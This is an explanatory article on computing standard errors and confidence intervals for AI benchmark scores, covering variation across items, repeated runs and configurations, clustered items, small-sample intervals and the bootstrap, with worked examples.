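# Standard errors for benchmark scores: across configurations and across items

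## Items, runs, configurations and the standard error

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. It depends partly on chance, because a language model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and because any benchmark holds only a few of the questions its makers could have written. Evaluators therefore often report a score with an error bar, a plus-or-minus figure for how much the score might have varied. There is more than one correct way to compute that figure, and the results can differ several-fold.

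Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, asked 16 models to solve each of 99 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, five times, and submitted every solution to the site's automatic checker. With the more detailed of two prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of the time. The paper gives two 95% intervals for that figure, both correct and both calculated from the same 495 answers. One is 18.2 percentage points wide and allows for the fact that the benchmark could have included other problems. The other is 4.1 points wide because it treats these 99 problems as fixed and allows only for random variation in the model's answers.

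### The table of results

An item is one question or task, and a benchmark has N of them. A run is one complete pass of a model through all the items with the settings unchanged, and K is the number of runs. The raw results form a table with a row for each item and a column for each run. Each cell contains a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. GPT-4.1's table in the LeetCode study has 99 rows and 5 columns. The invented table below has 10 rows and 4 columns, which is small enough to check the sums by hand.

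| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Run score** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | **0.60** |

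Most rows are all ones or all zeros, which is realistic. In the LeetCode data, the average model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

The score is the mean of all 40 cells, 24 of which are ones, so it is 0.60. Averaging the ten item means (rows) or the four run scores (columns) also gives 0.60, because every cell has the same weight either way. But the item means are much more spread out, ranging from 0 to 1, while the run scores stay between 0.5 and 0.7.

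Three formulas are enough to put numbers on this. For any list of n numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ:

- mean: x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n
- variance: s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / (n − 1)
- standard error of the mean: s / √n

The variance is roughly the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, s, is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the score.

| | Ten item means | Four run scores |
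|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sum of squared distances | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 1.65 / 9 = 0.183 | 0.02 / 3 = 0.0067 |
| Standard deviation | 0.428 | 0.082 |
| Standard error | 0.428 / √10 = 0.135 | 0.082 / √4 = 0.041 |
| 95% interval | 0.33 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

So one score of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.135 or of 0.041, depending on the direction of the averaging. (The two are not wholly separate, because each item mean rests on only four answers and so carries some run-to-run luck of its own.)

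The standard deviation describes how scattered the individual numbers are, and it settles near a fixed value as more of them are collected. The standard error describes how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the whole exercise, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 items of the same mix instead of ten, the standard deviation would stay near 0.43 and the standard error would fall to about 0.014.

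The standard deviation of the four run scores, 0.082, estimates how much the score varies from one run to another, so it is the right standard error when reporting a single run. An evaluator who reports the average of all four runs should instead quote 0.041, which is 0.082 divided by √4. A "±" in a results table could be either figure unless the table specifies which.

The 95% confidence interval in the last row is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This is the usual formula, and Miller (2024) recommends it for benchmark scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The 1.96 multiplier is suited to a fairly large number of independent values. Ten items and four runs are far too few, and a proper treatment would widen both intervals. Many published charts instead draw bars of one standard error either side of the mean. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard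 errors*, Arawjo (2026) points out that a bar of that length has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, though readers tend to assume it is nearly certain to do so.

### Three imagined repetitions

A standard error is an estimate of how much a score would vary if someone repeated the measurement. Usually nobody does, so the number has no meaning until the evaluator specifies what would change in a repetition and what would stay the same. For benchmark scores, the items, the runs or the configurations could change.

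One way to repeat an evaluation is to test the model on **new items**, meaning another N questions of the same kind. Miller's framework assumes that the items were drawn at random from an unseen, infinite population of possible questions. Anthropic, the company where Miller works, explains that the original conclusions should then generally hold on a new benchmark with the same spread of difficulty. The item-level standard error estimates how much the score would vary between such sets of questions, and it is computed from the spread in the column of item means.

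When a model answers the same questions several times under the same settings, the spread of its run scores gives a run-level standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise, and calls the variation from drawing different questions data noise. He warns that rerunning a benchmark, however many times, can never reveal data noise because the questions don't change.

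**New configurations.** A configuration is one set of choices for running a benchmark. It includes the wording of the prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) and the harness (the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and working loop). If the answers need grading, it also includes the judge, the language model that grades them. The imagined repetition is another competent team running the same items with its own reasonable choices. Replacing the K runs at the top of the table with C configurations, with the same arithmetic, gives a configuration-level standard error.

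This third repetition is easy to forget because the benchmark keeps the same name when the configuration changes. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that evaluators who cite the same benchmark often run different versions of it, with different prompts and settings, and that the software around the model has a huge effect on agentic tasks. Configuration can have a large effect on plain multiple-choice tests too. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran Mistral-7B, an older open model, on the ARC Challenge science questions with two common prompt styles. It scored 50.1% with one and 72.4% with the other. The scores differ by 22 points, but the margins printed beside them are under 3 points and reflect only variation across items.

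Reruns do not help here either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) treats repetition at a fixed prompt as a measurement of sampling noise only, since the wording never changes. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulates three judge models rating 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the same scoring instructions and five reruns of each combination. The reruns agreed closely, at about .93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability of a single rating fell to .74 once differences between wordings and between judges counted as error. Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are only weak evidence about any real judge.

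Biderman and colleagues reasonably consider variation across reruns, items, prompts and scoring systems all "interesting and valuable", but an evaluator who reports only one error bar has to choose which variation it should reflect.

### Targets, fixed factors and random factors

The choice depends on the quantity the score should estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names two possible estimands in its *New Report* (2026), which introduces its publication AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without specifying which of the two they want to estimate. The best estimate may be nearly the same for both, but the correct interval is different.

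Sometimes only the exact questions matter. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are public, where a learner only needs to be able to answer those questions. Another is a short list of famous open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems. For most benchmarks, he argues, people care about the underlying ability, so the error bar should account for the choice of questions. This seems right as a default, since hardly anyone cares about 99 particular LeetCode problems for their own sake.

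Statisticians express the same decision by classifying factors as fixed or random. A factor is anything that could vary from one measurement to another, such as the items, the prompt or the judge. If a school inspector visits two classrooms because parents complained about those two teachers, the report will be about those classrooms, so classroom is a fixed factor. If the inspector picks two classrooms out of thirty to form a view of the school, classroom is a random factor, and the 28 unvisited rooms become a source of uncertainty. The visits might be identical in both cases, so whether classroom is fixed or random depends on which classrooms the inspector wants to draw conclusions about.

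Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt wordings as random, because an evaluator wants conclusions that would hold for a different draw of either. He treats the model and the temperature as fixed, because people choose a model on purpose and a temperature is more like the dose of a drug than a sample from a population of temperatures. Judges can be treated as random or fixed. In Kishore's simulation, ratings averaged over four wordings and three judges had a reliability of .93 with the judges random and .98 with the judges fixed. The increase comes entirely from narrowing the claim, from what any capable judge model would decide to what these three decide, and Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim.

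### Coverage

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, and the share of repetitions in which it actually does is its coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes a long series of intervals, not any single one, and holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. They also observe that researchers often leave unclear which other data "might have been observed", which is the same problem as not stating what counts as a repetition.

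Coverage therefore depends on the target. Zhou and colleagues checked this by simulating 1,000 sets of results with known true values. Each set had 99 problems and five runs, and the simulation used variances taken from the model Qwen-Plus.

| Nominal 95% interval | Width in points | Contains the mean for all such problems | Contains the mean for the 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for new problems | 17.3 | 95.6% | 100% |
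| Built for the same 99 problems | 4.1 | 34.7% | 93.6% |
| Treats all 495 answers as independent | 8.4 | 66.6% | 100% |

The 4.1-point interval covers the mean for the 99 problems reasonably well, but it misses the mean for programming problems in general almost two times in three. The 17.3-point interval never misses the mean for the 99 problems, but only because it is four times as wide as it needs to be for that target. The interval in the bottom row is too narrow for programming problems in general and too wide for the 99 problems, so it is an error, unlike the pair of intervals around GPT-4.1's score.

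Adding items to a benchmark does not fix a mismatch between the interval and its target. Messing simulated intervals that reflect only the items when the target also includes other prompts and judges, and found that coverage got worse as the number of items grew. More items narrow the interval but do not reduce the shift caused by using one particular prompt and judge, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

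Even the well-matched interval depends on the false assumption that the items are a random draw from some larger population. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems on the site, and they admit that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation. The assumption is at least as unrealistic for most other benchmarks.

### What no error bar covers

Some faults recur in all three repetitions, and no standard error reflects them. If the answer key for item 9 in the invented table is wrong, and the model answered that item correctly all four times, the true score is 0.70. Correcting the key raises every run score by 0.10, so the spread between runs is unchanged and the run-level standard error stays at 0.041. The item-level standard error falls only slightly, from 0.135 to 0.122. Neither standard error would have revealed the 10-point mistake. New items would not expose this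 kind of mistake either if the same people wrote the new keys just as carelessly.

Automatic checkers have this weakness too. LeetCode's hidden tests are not exhaustive, so the site may accept a faulty program, and Zhou and colleagues state that their model of the uncertainty does not account for that. Judges can also share a bias. In the simulation, Kishore made all three judge models reward longer answers more than human raters did. The checks on reliability and on agreement with the human raters all still gave good results. Only a direct test of whether the gap between machine and human ratings grew with length revealed the bias.

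A benchmark may also test the wrong skill, and more runs would make its score more precise without correcting that. Biderman and colleagues describe benchmarks as proxies for a broader ability that is hard to define, and they doubt that multiple-choice knowledge tests reveal much about how a model behaves in realistic use. Messing treats this, along with whether the judge is correct, as a question of validity, which evaluators can settle only with outside evidence such as human labels.

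## The standard error across items

The formula s/√N follows from one fact about chance, which is that the variances of independent quantities add up. Suppose a model's results vary from question to question with variance σ² across the whole population of possible questions. The sum of N independent results then has variance Nσ². The score is that sum divided by N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. Nobody knows σ², so the evaluator substitutes s², the variance of the N results actually obtained, and takes the square root:

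- item-level standard error = √(s²/N)

If every item is simply right or wrong, s² depends only on the score. Call the score p. There are Np ones, each at a distance of 1 − p from the mean, and N(1 − p) zeros, each at a distance of p. The squared distances add up to Np(1 − p)² + N(1 − p)p², which simplifies to Np(1 − p). Dividing by N (strictly it should be N − 1, but this hardly matters when N is large) gives a variance of p(1 − p), so:

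- item-level standard error for right-or-wrong items = √(p(1 − p)/N)

This version needs only the score and the number of items, so a reader can calculate an error bar for a published score that came without one. The table shows error bars for benchmarks the size of HumanEval (short Python problems), SWE-bench Verified (repairs to open-source software) and MATH (competition problems). Each cell gives the standard error in percentage points, then the 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors.

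| Score | 164 items (HumanEval) | 500 items (SWE-bench Verified) | 5,000 items (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 (±7.7) | 2.2 (±4.4) | 0.7 (±1.4) |
| 80% | 3.1 (±6.1) | 1.8 (±3.5) | 0.6 (±1.1) |
| 95% | 1.7 (±3.3) | 1.0 (±1.9) | 0.3 (±0.6) |

MATH has thirty times as many items as HumanEval, but its standard errors are only five and a half times smaller. The standard error also shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%, which is a problem on small benchmarks.

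The shortcut is wrong for items with partial credit. In the invented table of ten items and four runs, the item means include values such as 0.75 and 0.25. The general formula gave a standard error of 0.135, while the shortcut, √(0.6 × 0.4/10), gives 0.155. For a given mean, scores are most spread out when they are all zeros and ones, so the shortcut tends to overstate the error when some scores fall in between. Miller points out that Meta made this mistake in its report on the Llama 3 models, where it used the right-or-wrong formula for every benchmark, including those with fractional scores.

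### Four assumptions

The items should be a random draw from a larger population, which is an idealisation for almost every benchmark. Some benchmark makers now state this assumption explicitly. *L2-Bench* (2026), for example, a set of 1,000 tasks in second-language education, treats its tasks as drawn from a "hypothetical super-population".

Sometimes the population is real and finite, as when an evaluator runs 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified to save money and only wants to know the score on all 500. The finite-population correction then multiplies the variance by 1 − 100/500, which makes the standard error about 11% smaller. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tried to predict how much a score's spread would grow when the problems came from fewer sources. Leaving out the finite-population terms made the predictions wrong by 13% to 35%.

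The draws should also be independent, so that picking one item does not change the chance of picking any other. Groups of related items make the formula's standard error too small. Quotas make it too large, because new versions of a benchmark would vary less than purely random draws if its makers always included the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. Qiu tested this on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. With the mix held constant from draw to draw, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the target 99% of the time, so they were wider than necessary.

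The assumption of finite variance is almost always safe. A score between 0 and 1, for example, cannot have a variance above 0.25. The assumption needs checking only when results have no upper limit, such as money earned in a simulated business, because one enormous result could then dominate both the mean and the standard error.

Finally, the normal approximation requires enough items. The central limit theorem states that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like. The derivation of σ²/N did not need this, but the 1.96 in a 95% interval does. Each reported score needs enough items of its own. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes FrontierMath as having about 300 problems split into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. So a bell curve may suit the overall score but be useless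 for a category score.

### Clustered items

Reading-comprehension benchmarks usually ask several questions about each passage. DROP has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions on it wrong, so a second question on the same passage provides less new information than a question on a new one. MGSM, a test of grade-school maths, also has related items, since each of its 250 problems appears in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items.

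When results are not independent, the variance of their sum includes a term for every pair of related items. Miller therefore recommends the clustered standard error, a standard tool in the social sciences:

- clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄))

SE is the ordinary item-level standard error. The sum Σ runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster and counts each pair twice, once in each order. A pair adds to the total if both scores are above the mean or both are below it, and subtracts from the total if one is above and the other below.

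Suppose a benchmark has four passages with three questions on each. The model answers six of the twelve correctly, so its mean score is 0.5, and each answer's score is 0.5 above or below the mean.

| Passage | Answers | Sum of distances from the mean | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | +1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
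| **Total** | | | **5.00** |

Squaring each passage's sum is a shortcut for adding every item's squared distance and every pair product within the passage. The squared distances total 12 × 0.25 = 3, and the pair products add 2, which makes 5. The ordinary standard error uses only the squared distances and is √(3/144) = 0.144, while the clustered one also includes the pair products and is √(5/144) = 0.186.

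If all the answers on passages A and B had been right and all those on C and D wrong, the total would have been 9 and the clustered standard error 0.25. Four independent questions would give the same standard error, since the other eight would have added no information.

Miller calculated both versions in 2024 with results from Anthropic's models of the time, and the differences were large on two of the three benchmarks:

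| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Survey statisticians call the square of this ratio the design effect, and dividing N by it gives an effective sample size. DROP's 9,622 questions were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 to about 700. If all clusters are the same size, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if clusters make no difference and 1 if all the items in a cluster have the same score.

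Qiu gives the clearest recent demonstration that related items can make scores vary more than the ordinary standard error implies. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of maths problems from templates. Qiu ran one small open model on these variants, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The design effect accounts for nearly all of this. With ρ = 0.74, the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points should grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, to 9.4 points.

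Clustering is much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories. Across 129 publicly available sets of results, the median ρ was only 0.034. But even a small ρ can matter when clusters are large. The average repository has about 42 tasks, so the design effect is roughly 1 + 41 × 0.034 = 2.4, which raises a standard error of 1.8 points to 2.8. The repositories are very unequal in size, which should raise the standard error further. This adjustment is necessary only if the repository is treated as a random factor, not if the claim is about these 12 alone.

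The right cluster is the unit that the benchmark's makers would sample anew, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the "unit of randomization". For MGSM, that is the maths problem rather than the language. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents break EU law. Its makers produced its 600 user requests by varying 60 originals, so they treated the 60 originals as the clusters.

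The clustered formula is also unreliable when there are few clusters, because it estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered benchmarks and found that the formula's intervals still contained the true value less often than they should. A Bayesian model with a separate difficulty for each cluster did much better. Qiu takes ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and uses it to widen the ordinary interval. On GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%, even for samples from a single repository.

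### Small benchmarks

Good test items can be expensive, and many benchmarks for advanced skills have fewer than a hundred. Bowyer and colleagues list a maths competition with 15 problems and MLE-bench with 75 machine-learning contests. To find out how the usual interval performs at such sizes, they simulated benchmarks for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 simulated benchmarks. They measured the coverage of each type of interval on these benchmarks.

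At N = 100, the nominal 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage, and coverage was worse at smaller sizes. The paper calls this "a fairly catastrophic failure". That seems fair for 3 or 10 items but rather strong for 100, where the shortfall is equivalent to making the error bars about a tenth too short.

Some cases are worse than the average, though. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and the benchmark has 20 items. The chance of 20 right answers is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. When that happens, p is 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, and the interval contains only 100%. So the interval misses the true value at least 36% of the time. This happens because the formula estimates the error from the score itself, so a lucky high score also gets an error bar that is too short.

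With 17, 18 or 19 right answers out of 20, the upper end of the interval is above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both defects in real results from the 15-problem maths competition and from a 20-question test of tool use.

Statisticians already know this. They call the usual interval for a proportion the Wald interval. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes its coverage as "particularly erratic" and advises against the interval for general use. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) puts its average coverage at 85.1% at a sample size of 20.

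### Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals

Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. The Wald interval measures everything with the standard error at the observed score. Wilson's method instead goes through every possible true accuracy θ and keeps those for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that θ itself implies. With z = 1.96, the condition is:

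- (p − θ)² ≤ z² × θ(1 − θ)/N

Solving this quadratic for θ gives the two ends of the interval:

- [p + z²/(2N) ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

The centre of the interval is the score the model would have if z² items (about four) were added, half of them answered correctly and half incorrectly. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes these added items as proxy observations. They pull the centre toward 50%, an effect that is strong when N is small and becomes negligible as N grows.

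For 20 correct out of 20, p = 1 and the condition reduces to θ ≥ N/(N + z²). The lower bound is 20/23.84, or 83.9%, so the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%.

The Bayesian alternative treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. After S right answers out of N, the true accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 20, the parameters are 21 and 1, and the probability that the true accuracy is below x is x²¹. Setting x²¹ equal to 0.025 and 0.975 gives an interval from 83.9% to 99.9%.

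| Interval | 20 right out of 20 | 18 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | 76.9% to 103.1% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| Beta posterior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 69.6% to 97.0% |

The Beta interval excludes 100% even after a perfect score because it cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end. Cutting all 5% off the bottom instead gives an interval of 86.7% to 100%.

On a large benchmark, the Wald and Wilson intervals differ little. For 400 correct answers out of 500, the Wald interval is 76.5% to 83.5% and the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%.

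Both replacements did well in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, but the main test favored the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. This guarantees correct coverage on average. The paper also reports tests in which the true accuracies did not follow the prior, such as when they were concentrated around 83%. In these tests, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as items were added.

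*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides a useful second check because it partly uses real benchmark results. Arawjo drew small samples from large benchmarks and measured coverage, treating the model's score on the full benchmark as the true value. He also ran simulations with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for right-or-wrong items.

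| Data and interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Simulated, bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Simulated, Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Real, Wald | 84.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Real, bootstrap | 85.5% | 90.9% | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Real, Wilson | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

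On real data, the Wald interval was fine on average by 100 items. It did worse in the simulations because they included many pass rates near 0% and 100%. So there is no single N at which the Wald interval becomes safe, as Bowyer and colleagues stress. A model that scores 98% needs many more items than one that scores 60%. The Wilson interval is the sensible default for right-or-wrong items because it is as easy to compute and no worse on large benchmarks.

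The choice of interval matters most for rare events. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents pass tasks without earning it, uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero. With no unearned passes in 20 tasks, the Wald interval implies certainty that the true rate is zero, while the Wilson interval extends to 16.1%.

The Wilson interval in this basic form still treats the items as independent. Anglin adapts it to clusters by replacing N with the effective sample size. Suppose the 20 correct answers were to four questions on each of five passages, and earlier results suggest ρ = 0.5. (ρ can't be estimated from the new results, since a perfect score has no variation.) The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, the effective sample size is 8, and the lower end of the interval drops from 83.9% to 67.6%. Anglin reduces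 the effective sample size further when there are few clusters. With only five, the lower end falls to about 51%. In her simulations of 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, this second reduction raised the coverage of an interval closely related to Wilson's from 93.0% to 94.7%.

### The bootstrap over items

Many evaluators get their standard errors from the bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw N items at random, with replacement, from the N in the benchmark, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the score on this new set, then repeat this perhaps 10,000 times. The standard deviation of those scores is the bootstrap standard error, and the range containing the middle 95% of them is the percentile interval, which is the interval in Arawjo's table above.

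For a plain average over independent items, the bootstrap gives nearly the same standard error as s/√N but takes more computation. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the bootstrap standard error of a mean, with unlimited redraws, as exactly √((N − 1)/N) times s/√N. On the invented ten-item table, that is 0.128 rather than 0.135. At 500 items, the two differ by a tenth of a percent. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

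The bootstrap doesn't help with small samples either, although people often use it for them. Resampling from 20 right answers can only produce 20 right answers, so the bootstrap interval after a perfect score has zero width too. In Arawjo's results, its coverage is almost the same as the Wald interval's at every sample size, and he advises against using bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

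The bootstrap is useful when the score is not a simple average, such as F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. F1 has no simple equivalent of p(1 − p)/N, but a computer can recalculate it for each redrawn set as easily as a mean. The bootstrap can still do poorly on small samples. Anglin simulated a category that made up 10% of the texts, and with 30 to 100 texts the plain bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage for F1. Adding one imaginary case of each kind (true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative) before redrawing brought coverage to about 95% in almost every condition.

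The bootstrap can also handle clusters if it redraws whole clusters instead of single items. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in strategic games, ran many repeated trials under each condition and redrew whole groups of trials. The resulting intervals had a median width 4.1 times that of Wilson intervals that treated every trial as independent. Redrawing single trials would have missed this extra width, as the Wilson intervals did, because both methods ignore the groups.

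This version needs a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's tests on GSM-Symbolic, its 95% intervals had 97% coverage with 50 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two repositories. It was zero when all 40 tasks came from a single repository, because every redraw returned the same tasks and the interval had no width.

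## The standard error across repeated runs

An evaluator can compute the item-level standard error from a single answer to each question. But if the model answers the same questions again, some answers change, and so does the score.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Once two answers differ by one token, everything after it can differ too, including the final result.

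At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), but the answer often still varies between runs because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digit is enough to swap them. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the calculation may be repeatable for any given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

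*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received the same prompt alone and in four different batches, always with greedy decoding. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the solo output at the 58th token. In the other three batches, it matched exactly. This example shows that batching can change the output, but not how often it does.

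Hardware and batch size can have a large effect on scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 maths competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

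Agents have further sources of variation, such as the timing of the tools they use. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models with two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model-harness pair ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at zero. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. At temperature zero, the run scores still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points, and the spread was never smaller than at the recommended temperature.

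### Splitting the variance

Suppose the model has a fixed chance pᵢ of answering item i correctly. If someone picks an item at random and asks the model once, the result varies for two reasons: some items are harder than others, and the answer to any one item depends partly on luck. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up:

- total variance = B + W
- B, the between-item variance, is the variance of the pᵢ across items
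- W, the within-item variance, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

To prove this for right-or-wrong items, let μ be the average of the pᵢ and m the average of their squares. Then B = m − μ² and W = μ − m, so B + W = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The between-item variance is 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675. The within-item variance is 0.16, because 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2 are both 0.16. The two variances add up to 0.2275, which is 0.35 × 0.65.

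The p(1 − p) in the shortcut √(p(1 − p)/N) estimates that total, μ(1 − μ). So with one answer per item, the item-level standard error already includes the run noise, although the evaluator can't tell how large that noise is. Adding a separate run-level term would count the noise twice.

With K independent runs, luck partly averages out within each item, which divides W by K. Differences in difficulty remain, so B stays the same:

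- item-level standard error = √((B + W/K)/N)
- run-level standard error = √(W/(NK))

The run-level formula leaves out B because the items are the same in every imagined repetition.

### Averaging over several runs

Miller works through a case in which the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of pᵢ is then 1/2 and the average of pᵢ² is 1/3, which makes B = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and W = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With 100 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

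| Runs (K) | Item-level standard error | Run-level standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 0 |

The run-level standard error approaches zero as the number of runs increases, because unlimited runs would give the model's exact average on these 100 items. The item-level standard error levels off at 2.9 because more runs add no new items. An evaluator who reports only run noise, as some leaderboards do, can shorten the error bar as far as the budget allows by adding runs.

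Counting the run noise twice would turn the 5.0 in the first row into 6.5. The mistake is easy to make with several runs too, because the spread of the item means still includes W/K. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the correct split, but their interval formula uses the raw spread of the item means as B and then adds a within-item term. The double counting has little effect with the 50 answers per item they collected, but with two it would lengthen the error bar in Miller's example by about 12%.

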